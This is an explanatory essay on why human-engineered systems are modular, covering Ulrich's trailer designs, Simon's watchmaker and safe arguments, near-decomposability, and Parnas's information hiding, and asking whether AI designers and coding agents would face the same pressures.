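# Why human-engineered systems are modular, and whether AI designers face the same pressure

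## The question and the ideas it uses

In engineering, modularity is the degree to which a system divides into modules, which are parts whose elements interact strongly with one another and only weakly with the rest of the system. Most large engineered systems are quite modular. A car has an engine, brakes and a gearbox, and a program has libraries and functions. Someone can usually repair one of these parts while knowing little about the others, which is much of why people can understand engineered systems. One explanation for modularity is that human designers can keep only a few interactions in mind at a time. If that is the only reason, a designer without this limit has no reason to make modules, and such designers may be starting to appear. *Beyond Human-Readable* (2026), a paper on programming conventions, cites reports of software teams whose AI agents write all of the code while people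 only review it. But several other explanations would apply to any designer, human or not.

### One trailer, built two ways

In *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, Ulrich (1995) compares two designs for a cargo trailer. In the modular design, a separate part does each of six jobs: a hitch connects the trailer to a vehicle, a box keeps weather off the cargo, a fairing (a panel that smooths the airflow) reduces air drag, a bed carries the load, springs cushion the ride, and wheels pass the weight to the road. The other design does the same six jobs without separate springs. Slots cut into the upper and lower halves of its body leave strips of material between them that flex as leaf springs. The cargo hangs on straps from the strips in the upper half, the axle attaches to the strip in the lower half, covers close the slots, and a nosepiece contains the hitch.

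Suppose an owner wants a softer ride. With the modular trailer, a mechanic has to know how stiff the springs are and how they attach to the adjacent parts, but nothing about the box or the fairing. With the slotted trailer, the mechanic must recut or replace the body, and so also has to know whether a thinner strip will hold the cargo and whether the shell will still keep the rain out. Ulrich then considers a maker who offers trailers with and without drag reduction, two hitches, and three grades each of weather protection, load rating and ride, for a total of 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 different trailers. The modular design covers them all with 13 types of component: one fairing, two hitches, three boxes, three beds, three spring assemblies and one wheel assembly. (Ulrich prints the total as 12, but his own list adds up to 13.) The slotted design needs 73, including 27 versions of the upper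 half, because that piece affects weather protection, load rating and ride, each of which comes in three grades.

The slotted trailer is an integral design, the opposite of a modular one, because it spreads its functions over strongly coupled parts. Two parts are coupled if changing one alters how the other behaves or must be designed. An interface is what designers of the rest of a system must know about a module to use it. The interface between the modular trailer's box and bed includes the size of the contact surfaces, the positions and sizes of the bolt holes, and the greatest force the joint must bear.

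Two parts can be coupled even when the joint between them is tidy, because changing one may still require changing the other. Ulrich draws one version in which the box grips the bed in a slot cut to the bed's thickness, so anyone who thickens the bed for heavier cargo must change the box too. Coupling is never quite zero, since making one part a thousand degrees hotter would require a new design for almost any neighbouring part. Ulrich therefore counts two parts as coupled only if a useful change to one would require a change to the other, so how modular a thing is depends partly on which changes people expect to make.

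### Modular and legible are different things

Legibility is the extent to which a person can tell how a system works from its structure. Modularity usually makes a system more legible, because a person can study one module at a time, but a system can have either property without the other.

*Search versus design*, Flint's essay on why people find machine-learning systems harder to trust than engineered ones, discusses a neural network that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The network is very easy to use as a component, because it takes in a picture and returns a label, and a programmer can build on it without looking inside. But when Flint wrote, nobody knew how to divide its insides into clear subsystems. Someone could join fifty such networks through narrow interfaces and get a thoroughly modular system that nobody could explain. By contrast, the integral trailer took only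 a few sentences to explain, and a hammer would take even fewer.

Flint calls an artefact comprehensible when it has a simple and accurate account, its parts do too, and only a limited amount of work is needed to connect the parts to the whole. How much work counts as limited depends on the reader, as does how large a module can be. A module of four hundred interacting elements might suit a designer who can follow all of them but be too large for a person who can follow only ten. Comprehension also depends on familiarity. People readily grasp a complicated set of linked database tables because they already have the concepts, while many struggle with a ring in abstract algebra despite its short definition. A machine could divide its designs into cleanly separated modules that correspond to nothing a person has a word for.

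Cutting a system into small pieces does not guarantee legibility either. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) describes an indexing program made of five short pieces, each simple to write. Parnas says a reader could understand the pieces only as a whole because they depended on shared tables, which makes them barely modules by the definition above.

### The bounded-cognition explanation

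Working memory is the information a designer can hold and use at one time while solving a problem. *Beyond Human-Readable* uses the psychologist George Miller's figure of about seven items for people. A language model's nearest counterpart is its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. However, the model may not use every dependency in a text that fits inside the window.

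The bounded-cognition explanation is that engineered systems are modular because their designers can consider only a few interactions at once. Programmers have long believed this about themselves. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) wrote, "As a slow-witted human being I have a very small head," and concluded that programmers must organise a program so that their limited powers are enough to show that it works. In *On the Cognitive Foundations of Modularity*, Monteiro (2011) likewise writes that modularity has "deep roots in human cognition", but adds that few studies had looked into them.

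Counting possible interactions shows how modules could help a designer with limited memory. A system of *n* elements has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, so a thousand elements make 499,500 pairs. If they are divided into ten modules of a hundred, a designer working inside one module faces only 4,950 pairs, and there are 45 pairs of modules whose interactions must also be settled. If a designer can track *B* interactions at once, and every pair within a module interacts, the largest manageable module has roughly √(2*B*) elements. This predicts that a designer with a hundred times more memory could manage modules only about ten times larger.

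If this were the only reason for modules, a designer with a much larger working memory would make none in a system that fits entirely in its memory, and fewer, larger ones in a system that doesn't. Flint points out that the vast majority of valid programs are spaghetti code, so a designer with no use for modules would rarely produce them by chance, even if it had no preference for tangled designs.

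Part of Dijkstra's own argument, though, doesn't depend on the limits of the human mind. He considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications on the machine of his day would have taken more than 10,000 years, so confidence in the circuit had to come from its structure. Modern computers are far faster, but a 64-bit multiplier has 2¹²⁸ cases, and even a designer with unlimited memory couldn't test them one by one.

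### Explanations that could bind any designer

Designers may have several reasons for making a product modular, so it is rarely possible to tell from the finished product why they did it. In *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, Baldwin and Clark (2006) list three purposes: keeping complexity manageable, allowing parallel work, and allowing for an uncertain future. Only the first is plainly about the limits of a designer's mind.

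Any searcher saves effort by solving a problem in pieces. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates this with a safe whose dials click when they reach the right setting. A burglar can open it in a few hundred trials, but a silent safe would take longer than a lifetime. The design theorist Christopher Alexander used an example with light bulbs, which is retold in *Complexity, Requirement and Modules*, an article from the programmers' association ACCU. Each second, a lit bulb has an even chance of going out, and a dark bulb has an even chance of coming on if a neighbour is lit. Lit bulbs stand for unfinished work, so the time until they are all dark is the time a repair and its knock-on effects take to settle. If a hundred bulbs are all neighbours of one another and one starts lit, then each bulb has an even chance of being lit or dark every second until all are dark. That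 takes 2¹⁰⁰ seconds on average, vastly longer than the age of the universe. If the bulbs are split into ten separate groups of ten, only one group ever lights, and it goes dark after 2¹⁰ seconds on average, about 17 minutes.

That arithmetic doesn't depend on memory, so giving a designer more memory should not change the size of its modules. But the argument assumes that the designer works by trial and repair. It would not apply to a designer who could foresee all the knock-on effects. A larger working memory may bring a designer somewhat closer to that foresight, in which case its modules would grow.

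Modularity also helps when requirements change. Under Parnas's rule of information hiding, each module should conceal one design decision that is likely to change, so that each change takes less work. For physical products, the prediction is again that AI designers face the same pressure, since a worn tyre ought to mean a new tyre and not a new trailer, whoever designed it. Software is less clear, because much of the work of changing it is thinking. Two of Ulrich's manufacturing cases suggest how the pressure might fade. Makers of disposable razors and cigarette lighters often choose integral designs, because nobody needs to replace one part of something cheap enough to throw away. And a factory with computer-controlled rolling and laser cutting could make all 73 component types of the integral trailer to order at a reasonable cost. An AI designer that could rewrite a program as easily as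 such a factory cuts a new panel would gain less from confining each change to one place.

Dividing work among teams is another reason to make products modular. Teams can design the components of a modular product in parallel, with infrequent and structured communication, whereas Ulrich expects the designers of an integral product to form one core team and talk constantly. He judges that in most cases the performance lost to modularity is small compared with the savings in project management. A single designer with an enormous memory, doing a whole department's work, would not need those savings and could make fewer and larger modules, or none. Many AI agents working in parallel might need as many modules as people do. A single coding agent, which is a language model that writes, runs and revises software over many steps, might need as many too. According to *Beyond Human-Readable*, such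 an agent starts each session with no knowledge of the code, so its successive sessions are rather like separate designers who have never spoken to each other.

Connections can require material and energy or introduce delay. Simon mentions this only briefly, remarking that in most physical and biological systems the parts that interact strongly also lie close together, while nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interaction at a distance. Where long links require more material or energy or add more delay, tight local clusters reduce the burden. A designer with a better memory would face the same pressure to use such clusters, because memory doesn't change what the links require. In source code, a call to a distant function takes almost no effort to write, so this explanation accounts for little of the modularity there.

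Physical limits can also push designers towards integral designs. Some high-performance motorcycles save weight by having no separate frame, because the engine and transmission casing is strong enough to serve as one. Whitney (2005) argues in *Physical Limits to Modularity* that severe limits on weight, space or energy force designers to combine functions in one part, and his figures suggest how much effort this takes. About 300 people can bring a microprocessor with three million parts to production in three years. A car has only some 10,000 parts but takes 750 to 1,500 people about four years, in large part because its components behave differently together than they do alone. If human designers avoid some useful combinations because they are too hard to think through, a designer with more memory would use more of them, and its machines would be less modular.

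Another explanation is that the world looks more modular than it is. Simon suspected that complex systems without a hierarchy of parts may "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". He declined to say how much of the pattern this explains, though he thought the advantages of hierarchy in evolving systems were at least half the truth. On this explanation alone, we would expect a designer with a larger memory to build no differently, but to notice integral systems that people overlook. We would also expect people inspecting its work to tend to find the modules and miss the rest.

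Writers on AI-made software already disagree along these lines. Heath, a programmer writing in March 2026, reports increasingly hearing that clean structure only ever served human readers and can be dropped once nobody reads the code, a view he says he can partly understand. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) likens module boundaries to a blindfold on the model, yet grants that they help to control dependencies, verify programs and let components evolve separately. That is a large concession, because those benefits do not obviously depend on who writes the code. By contrast, *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) still counts modular decomposition as a primary defence against runaway complexity. In *AI-friendly code?* (2026), the programmer Mark Seemann starts from the limits of human memory and wonders whether code built from a few parts at every level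 would also help language models, since large programs can overflow their context windows.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical argument can show that every designer who meets its assumptions faces a pressure toward modularity, but not how strong that pressure is in a real project. Experiments with people give direct evidence about bounded cognition, because experimenters can vary how much the parts of a problem depend on each other and see how well volunteers solve it. However, they can't give volunteers much larger memories. Simulated evolution produces designs without a mind. If those designs are modular, then modularity doesn't require cognitive limits, though such limits may still contribute to it when people do the designing.

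Measurements of existing software and machines show which conditions accompany modularity. People made nearly all of those products, usually in teams and for changing markets, so several explanations predict the same pattern and are hard to distinguish using these measurements. Circuits and neural networks produced by automated search are useful here because the search can still penalize connections when no human does the designing.

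Code written by AI agents is the most direct evidence on the question, but the models learned from human programs and may produce modules by imitation. Experiments that set agents the same task in modular and in tangled code partly avoid this problem by measuring whether the modules help, although an agent trained on modular code may also be better at reading it. Whether people could still follow what such agents build is a separate question that has to be tested with human readers.

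## Simon's argument from assembly and search

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found artificial intelligence, gave the best-known mathematical reasons to expect complex systems to be modular, whoever or whatever makes them. He wrote more about cells, molecules, firms and empires than about machines. He used the word "hierarchy" for a system made of subsystems that are themselves made of smaller subsystems, whether or not anyone is in charge. This idea is looser than modularity. Simon counts even a diamond as a hierarchy, though a very flat one, because it is made of carbon atoms, which have parts of their own. His 1962 paper contains several arguments, and a larger working memory would weaken some of them much more than others.

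### The two watchmakers

Simon imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by customers telephoning. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. That makes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 small jobs per watch, and when the telephone rings he loses only his work on the current job. If each man has a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted every time he adds a part, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

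That is about twice the right answer. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for a computer systems course at MIT, credits Nancy Lynch with pointing out the mistake and Tom Leighton with the correct method. Call the chance of interruption *p*. A part goes in safely with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it takes *T* = 1/(1 − *p*) tries, and before each try the watchmaker must have all the earlier parts in place. If *S*ₖ is the average number of placements it takes to reach *k* parts, then *S*ₖ = *T*(1 + *S*ₖ₋₁). For an assembly of *s* parts this adds up to *T* + *T*² + … + *T*ˢ, which simplifies to

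((1 − *p*)⁻ˢ − 1)/*p*.

Tempus therefore needs 2,316,257 placements for a watch and Hora needs 1,174, a ratio of 1,973. Simon had in effect counted five placements for each of Hora's attempts at a subassembly. That is about right for attempts interrupted by the telephone, but nine in ten attempts succeed, and each of those takes ten placements.

### A builder who is rarely interrupted

Hora still wins easily, but only because *p* is as high as 1 in 100. Neither Simon nor Saltzer works out what happens when *p* is lower, so the figures below are this report's own extension of Saltzer's formula.

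Joining *s* pieces into one reduces the number of loose pieces by *s* − 1, so a watch of *n* parts needs about (*n* − 1)/(*s* − 1) assemblies. A builder who uses small subassemblies loses little work to each telephone call but has to complete more assemblies. The total work is smallest when *s* is roughly √(2/*p*).

| Chance of interruption per part | Best subassembly size | Time for 1,000 parts in one run, against the best subassemblies | Time for 100,000 parts in one run, against the best subassemblies |
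|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 14 parts | about 2,000 times as long | about 10⁴³³ times as long |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 140 parts | 4% longer | about 2,200 times as long |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1,400 parts | one run is quickest | 5% longer |

For a watch of 1,000 parts, a builder with a 1 in 10,000 chance of interruption has almost no reason to use subassemblies. A slight gain in weight or performance from an integral design could outweigh the 4% saving. But with 100,000 parts, the same builder would be in Tempus's position. The benefit of subassemblies depends on *n* × *p*, roughly the number of interruptions to expect while placing every part once. A single run takes little extra time when that number is well below one, but is hopeless when it is ten. More reliable designers therefore escape the pressure toward modules only if they don't take on correspondingly larger projects,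 and they probably will take them on.

The best subassembly size grows as the square root of the builder's reliability, so a builder who is a hundred times more reliable should make subassemblies only ten times larger. The bounded-cognition explanation gave the same relationship from quite different assumptions, with module size growing as the square root of the number of interactions a designer can track. If AI designers made modules several times larger than people do, that alone would therefore not show which explanation was right.

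In this model, using subassemblies that are too small adds very little work. A builder with a 1 in 10,000 chance of interruption at each placement who kept to Hora's ten-part subassemblies would do only about 10% more work than with the best size. An AI designer that had learned to use small modules from human examples would therefore have only a weak reason to switch to larger ones, unless each extra joint took more work than placing one part, as it often does in real machines.

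Simon also claims that the time a complex form takes to evolve grows only with its number of levels, so going from 1,000 parts to 10,000 adds just one level's worth of time. This can be true of molecules in a solution, where many subassemblies form at once, but not of Hora working alone, who would have ten times as many parts to place. It could also be true of a hundred watchmakers in one workshop. Without interruptions, a hundred Horas could finish a 1,000-part watch in the time it takes to place 30 parts. Tempus would need the time for all 1,000, because his method gives a helper nothing to do. The time saved by working in parallel would give large groups of AI agents a reason to use subassemblies even if they never lost any work.

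### What an interruption could be in design work

Hora and Tempus are assembling watches that somebody has already designed. To apply the parable to design, we have to read *p* as the chance, at each decision, that something wipes out the unfinished work. A designer might lose track of how the pieces fit together, or find an early mistake that spoils everything built on it. A client might change the requirements. A coding agent's session might end before it has written down what it worked out. A larger working memory should help a designer keep track of the pieces, and it may prevent some mistakes, but it doesn't stop clients from changing the requirements.

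A more serious difficulty is that designers, unlike Tempus, can usually save unfinished work. His watch falls apart when he puts it down, which a clamp could have prevented. A half-finished drawing is still on the desk after a telephone call, and a programmer can save a tangled program and go back to yesterday's version. Saving preserves the design but not the designer's understanding of it, so someone who returns to a tangled design has to work out again how its parts fit together. Modules reduce this work, but how much work there is depends on how quickly the designer can read and how much it can hold in mind, which brings the argument back to cognitive limits.

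Hora's method also does not guarantee that the watch's design is modular. His subassemblies only have to hold together when he puts them down. The wheels in one could still mesh so closely with the wheels in another that nobody could redesign either subassembly alone, which would make the design integral even though the watch is assembled from modules.

Simon's account of evolution has a similar gap. He argues that complex forms arise much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, and concludes that complex systems in nature will mostly be hierarchies. Critics accept the need for stable intermediate forms but deny that these have to be separate parts. They point to the biologist Stuart Kauffman's models of gene networks, in which each gene is either on or off and a fixed rule sets its next state from the present states of a few other genes. Even when Kauffman chose the connections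 and rules at random, the network settled into a repeating cycle of states. In some of these networks, the same cycle usually resumes after a small disturbance. The network is stable as a whole, so evolution could move from one stable network to another without joining finished parts together.

The models don't show that tangled networks are easy to improve. A mutation or a designer changes the connections, and surviving that is different from recovering when one gene flips. Researchers have to run simulations to find out how evolving networks cope with changed connections. But the logical point seems right, and it applies to software. A programmer can keep a tangled program working by testing it after every change and undoing any change that fails. Each working version is then a stable intermediate form that doesn't have to be modular.

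### The safe

The safe gives a stronger argument, because a clamp would not help the burglar. It has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar can expect to try half of the 10²⁰ combinations, or 5 × 10¹⁹. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 tries for each and 500 in all. At one try a second, that takes less than nine minutes. If the dials are silent, a machine that tries a billion combinations a second would need about 1,600 years. A better memory would not help, since the estimate assumes that the burglar never tries the same combination twice.

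In Simon's safe example, a click stands for any partial result that a searcher can recognise as progress, such as a useful intermediate step in a proof. Simon thought the watch example greatly understated the savings from hierarchy, because the watchmakers' parts come together in the right order. He thought the safe example might overstate them, because every arrangement is assumed to be equally likely.

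Most design problems probably lie between the two safes. Suppose, to extend Simon's example, that the lock clicks only when both dials in a pair are right. The burglar needs about 5 × 5,000 = 25,000 tries. If it clicks only when five dials are right together, he needs about 10 billion. Each dial added to a group multiplies the work on that group by a hundred, so a searcher a hundred times faster can manage groups only one dial larger. In the watch model, by contrast, a hundredfold improvement made the best subassembly ten times larger. For a designer that works mainly by trial and error, then, even a huge gain in speed would hardly change the size of its modules.

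This argument holds only if the problem can be divided into parts that can be solved separately. If the right setting for the safe's third dial depends on the second, a click from the third is no longer useful once the second has moved. Whitney's machines are often like this, since a part that does several jobs at once has to suit all of them together. Designing such a part one function at a time would probably produce something that worked but was heavier than necessary. The safe example shows why searchers tend to find modular designs, but not that those designs are the best available. Simon's similarly limited claim about nature is that hierarchies are common because they are the complex forms that have had time to evolve.

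Simon also notes that a person can do without signs of partial progress when a problem resembles an earlier one, because they can try what worked before and skip much or all of the search. Language models are trained on an enormous number of designs, so they may be able to reproduce a familiar integral design without searching. They would still have to search on an unfamiliar problem, as a person would.

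### Near-decomposability

Simon's remaining argument is about how systems behave once they exist. He imagines a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room is nearly uniform in temperature after several hours, though the rooms still differ from one another. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

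We can write the rates of heat flow as a matrix, with a row and a column for every cubicle. With made-up numbers, a building of two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each might look like this:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **A2** | 100 | – | 1 | 0 |
| **B1** | 0 | 1 | – | 100 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |

The large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and the numbers outside the blocks are zero or small. Simon calls such a matrix nearly decomposable, and he uses the same term for a system whose subsystems interact weakly but not negligibly. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had proved this for systems with such matrices by showing that one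 can treat the whole as a set of independent subsystems plus a smaller system with one variable for each subsystem.

If the cubicles in room A start at 10 and 30 degrees and those in room B at 20 and 60, room A soon settles near 20 degrees and room B near 40, and both then drift slowly to 30. With the numbers in the table, differences within a room fade about 200 times as fast as the difference between the rooms. If both cubicles in room B had started at 40 degrees, room A would have warmed up in almost the same way, because only room B's average affects it in the long run. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to track the building's temperatures.

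This has two benefits. The designer can represent each module by a few summary figures, which saves memory and calculation, though that helps less if the designer is a machine that can easily track the details inside every module. A disturbance in one module also takes a while to affect the rest, which leaves time to repair it. The system's owner gets this second benefit however capable the designer was.

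Simon admits that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small fraction of all conceivable systems. He thinks they are common in nature partly because strong bonds get used up. Oxygen and hydrogen atoms, for example, use up their strong bonds in forming water molecules, which then attract other things only weakly. Among people, he says, the limit is attention, because a person can hold only one conversation at a time and can't be friends with very many others. Here a cognitive limit does set the size of the modules. It would not apply in the same way to AI agents if each could exchange messages with thousands of others at once, and a group of such agents might form much larger units than a human firm does.

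He also found an exception in the economy. Most prices depend strongly on only a few others, but consumers' spending is strongly linked to almost every industry. Machines have similar exceptions, such as a power supply or a limit on total weight, which link parts that otherwise have little to do with each other.

Paul Cilliers, a philosopher who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, agrees that complex systems must have hierarchical structure but finds near-decomposability "a little optimistic". He says the connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. If one of the rooms had a sprinkler that went off at 35 degrees, for example, a slow leak of heat through the wall could set it off and flood the room, and no average temperature would describe what happened next.

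Some nonlinear systems still behave roughly as the sum of their parts. Bousquet and Slotine (2015), in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*, analyse systems whose modules are contracting, meaning that the effect of each module's starting conditions fades exponentially fast. The room with the sprinkler isn't contracting, because it stays wet after the heat has gone. A voltage regulator that returns to its set level after every disturbance comes much closer to contracting. Engineers can choose components that settle in this way, so Cilliers's objection is probably more damaging for natural systems than for engineered ones.

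### Whether the hierarchy is in the system or in the observer

Near-decomposability also makes systems easier to understand. Simon notes that people asked to draw a face usually outline it first, then add the eyes, nose and mouth, then details such as pupils and lashes. They seem to remember the face as a topical outline. Such an outline omits how a detail of one feature relates to a detail of another, so people tend to lose that information, but the loss does little harm in a nearly decomposable system.

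Simon suspected that people overlook complex systems without a hierarchy, because analysing one would require knowing and calculating the interactions of its elementary parts in detail beyond our "capacities of memory or computation". He left open whether we can understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it looks hierarchical because we miss the parts that are not. If his arguments from assembly and search are weaker than he thought, more of the hierarchy we see may come from what we overlook.

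Saltzer's notes include some evidence for that. He cites the weather as a large system with no real hierarchy, and says meteorologists model it as a hierarchy only because this makes the model tractable. Simon said a chart of who talks to whom would show a well-defined hierarchy, but Saltzer lists a chart of who knows whom among his counterexamples and remarks that Simon "manages to see hierarchy everywhere". *Complex systems* (2011), a blog post on social science, adds trade unions and business lobbies, which affect government without being part of it. A lobby may influence both a public agency's policy and a hospital system's business strategy, so it doesn't belong inside either.

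Foss (2006), in *Simon on Hierarchy*, summarises a historical version of this objection by the information scientist Philip Agre. Agre argues that Simon was writing against general systems theory, a movement that favoured self-organisation over hierarchy, and that the patterns Simon saw became visible at a time of great faith in large, centrally managed organisations. Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, describes Simon's attitude to the movement more mildly, as intrigued but cautious. Agre's history gives us a reason to be wary of Simon's choice of examples, and so of his claim that hierarchy is everywhere, but it does not affect the arithmetic of the watch or the safe. Simon also said that his hierarchies need not involve authority, and that even in a firm the formal hierarchy exists only on paper.

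For an AI designer, the more interesting of Saltzer's examples are systems that began with little hierarchy and acquired it later. Early file systems kept all files in one flat list, and early computer networks did the same with machine names. The World Wide Web had no hierarchy until directories such as Yahoo began to impose one. Saltzer suggests that such systems were newly thought up, so the pressures Simon describes had not yet had time to act on them. The same would be true of a program that an AI agent writes in one go. If it were tangled, we could infer little about how it would look after ten years of repairs.

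Hierarchy can also appear in systems that don't need stable subassemblies. Saltzer points out that the designers of the internet's naming system put it together only once or twice, so they didn't have to worry about interruptions like those in Simon's watchmaker parable. They made it hierarchical to divide the work, so that each organisation could name its own computers without asking a central office.

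Saltzer gives arguments against hierarchy, which Simon does not. A hierarchical design may need more components, rule out a function that somebody wants, or be hard to adapt to new circumstances. The right hierarchy can also be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones. Carroll, in *Dimensions of Participation in Simon's Design*, takes a similar lesson from the software engineer Fred Brooks, that a designer's first division of a complex system is more or less always wrong. Simon's examples leave this difficulty out, because Hora already knows which ten parts go together and the safe comes with separate dials. A real designer has to discover how to divide the system, often by building it one way and then rearranging it. A designer with a larger working memory could compare more divisions before choosing one, and might well produce cleaner modules than people do.

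## Parnas's argument from change and divided work

David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed information hiding as a rule for deciding where to divide a program. The designer lists the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and gives each one its own module. Parnas remarked that the systems people most often cited as problem cases were already highly modular and used the best techniques of the day. He concluded that the benefits of modules depended on where the boundaries ran.

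### Two ways to divide an indexing program

Parnas's example is an indexing program that makes a keyword-in-context index, which lists each line of a text under every word in it. The program repeatedly moves the first word of a line to the end, then sorts all the resulting lines alphabetically. From the title "Notes on Structured Programming" it makes four entries, beginning with "Notes", "on", "Structured" and "Programming". Parnas thought a good programmer could write the program in a week or two, but he treated it as if it were a large project.

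The first version has a module for each processing step. An input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each machine word (the unit in which memory holds data). A shifting module makes a table of where each shifted line begins, and an alphabetizing module makes a sorted version of that table. An output module prints the index from the sorted table and the stored text. A fifth module runs the other four in order. Small experiments suggested to Parnas that most programmers would divide the program roughly like this.

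The second version adds a module for storing lines. Other modules get a character, such as the third character of the second word of line seven, by calling one of this module's functions, so only the storage module depends on how the text is stored. The shifting module has similar functions for the shifted lines, and the rest of the program can use those lines as if they were stored in full, even if they aren't. The alphabetizing module has a function that finds which shifted line comes first, second or hundredth in the sorted index, and no other module depends on when the sorting happens.

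Parnas then lists five decisions that somebody might want to change.

| Decision to change | Modules to edit if each is a processing step | Modules to edit if each hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the text in main memory | All five | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into a machine word | All five | Line storage |
| Making a table of shifted lines instead of storing them in full | Shifting, alphabetizing, output | Shifting |
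| Sorting the whole list once, before printing | Alphabetizing, output | Alphabetizing |

Making all five changes requires at least 16 module edits in the first version and five in the second. The comparison favours the second version partly because Parnas designed it with changes like these in mind. Information hiding makes only anticipated changes easier. If a client wanted every entry to show a page number, for example, a programmer would probably have to edit the input, storage and output modules in either version.

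Anticipating changes is hard even in a small program. Parnas admits that his second version wrongly fixed the order in which the shifting module lists its lines. This ruled out a design in which that module produces the lines in alphabetical order, leaving the alphabetizing module with nothing to do. A designer with a larger memory might notice more of these possibilities but would still have to guess what clients will want.

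Parnas had more success with his other example, a translator for a simple programming language. A translator can either convert a whole program into machine code before running it or carry out the instructions one at a time, and programmers usually divide the two kinds into modules differently. When Parnas's group designed each module to hide a decision, the same division suited both kinds, and they could reuse many of the routines with only slight changes.

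### One designer who remembers everything

Parnas expected three benefits from modules. Separate groups could write them with little communication, which would shorten development. Programmers could drastically change one module without changing the others. And people could study the system one module at a time. Only the third benefit is directly about how much a mind can take in, and he gives the least evidence for it. He calls it his "subjective judgment" that the second version is easier to understand.

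The first benefit depends on having several workers. Cunningham explains in *Revealing the Secrets of David Parnas* that Parnas thought of a module as a work assignment for a programmer or group. In the first version of the index, the groups would have to design the shared tables together before they could work separately, and they would need to take care because the tables affect the speed of every module. In the second version, they would only have to agree on the names of some functions and their inputs and outputs. A single designer who remembered everything could change the tables without consulting anyone, so it would lose nothing by using the first version.

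The second benefit is more durable. A designer with perfect memory would know every place that relied on the old way of storing characters, so it wouldn't have to search for them as people do, but it would still have to edit those places and test the results. If a change affects 500 places and each edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 39%, compared with 0.1% for a change that affects one place. For a designer who makes a mistake in only 1 in 100,000 edits, the chance with 500 places is 0.5%, and hiding the decision has much less value. As with Simon's watchmakers, a more reliable designer faces less pressure to build modular systems only if its systems don't grow in proportion to its reliability.

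Some of the affected code may also be outside the designer's control. If other companies have written programs that read the index's tables directly, the designer can't change the tables without breaking those programs, however well it remembers its own code.

Cunningham notes that designers can let several modules rely on an aspect of a system that is unlikely to change. An AI designer that was better than people at predicting which decisions would last could therefore follow Parnas's information-hiding rule and still produce more tightly coupled programs than people do.

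### Modules that disappear when the program runs

Parnas warns that his second version could be much slower than the first. The program constantly fetches characters to compare and print lines, and in the second version each fetch is a call to another module. If these are ordinary procedure calls, in which the computer sets aside its current work, jumps to another routine and then returns, they could take up much of the running time.

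His remedy is to let programmers write as if they were calling procedures, but have a tool assemble the program differently. The tool would often copy the routine's instructions into the place that needs them, and elsewhere use a faster, specialised kind of jump. Modern compilers, which translate programs into machine code, routinely do the copying. Parnas accepted that the boundaries between modules might no longer be clear in the finished code, so he wanted the computer to also keep the other representations of the program and a way of mapping between them.

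Parnas says that his two versions could be identical once assembled. They would differ only in the forms people use to change, document and understand the program. A modular design therefore doesn't always make software slower, whereas a bolted joint in one of Whitney's machines adds weight however the engineers draw it. People may also be unable to tell from a running program whether its design was modular. An AI designer could work from a clear modular version and deliver only the tangled machine code, and people would need the modular version to follow what the AI had done.

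### The option value of modules

Parnas counts the modules that a change affects, but he doesn't put a value on being able to make the change. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) values that ability by treating each module as an option, which is a right to act without an obligation to. The owner can try a new version of a module and keep the old one if the new one is worse. The calculation comes from Clark and Baldwin's book *Design Rules* (2000).

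Suppose a firm redesigns a whole system. The value of the new version minus that of the old one varies randomly, following a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *S*. If the firm had to adopt every redesign, a redesign would be worth nothing on average. But it can reject the bad ones, which then count as zero, so the average value is

∫₀^∞ *x* · e^(−*x*²/2*S*²) / (*S*√(2π)) d*x* = *S*/√(2π) ≈ 0.4*S*.

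Now suppose the system consists of *n* equal modules. Rodrigues and Armada (2005), in *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, set out the assumptions of the model. The variance of a module's value is proportional to the number of tasks in it, the modules' values are uncorrelated, and splitting the system doesn't change the distribution for the whole. Each module then has a variance of *S*²/*n* and a standard deviation of *S*/√*n*, so the option to replace it is worth 0.4*S*/√*n*. All *n* options together are worth

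*n* × 0.4*S*/√*n* = 0.4*S*√*n*.

With 25 modules, each option is worth 0.08*S* and the total is 2*S*, five times the value for the undivided system. The firm gains because it can keep a good new gearbox even if the new engine is bad. In effect, it picks the best of about 34 million (2²⁵) combinations of old and new modules after testing only 25 new modules.

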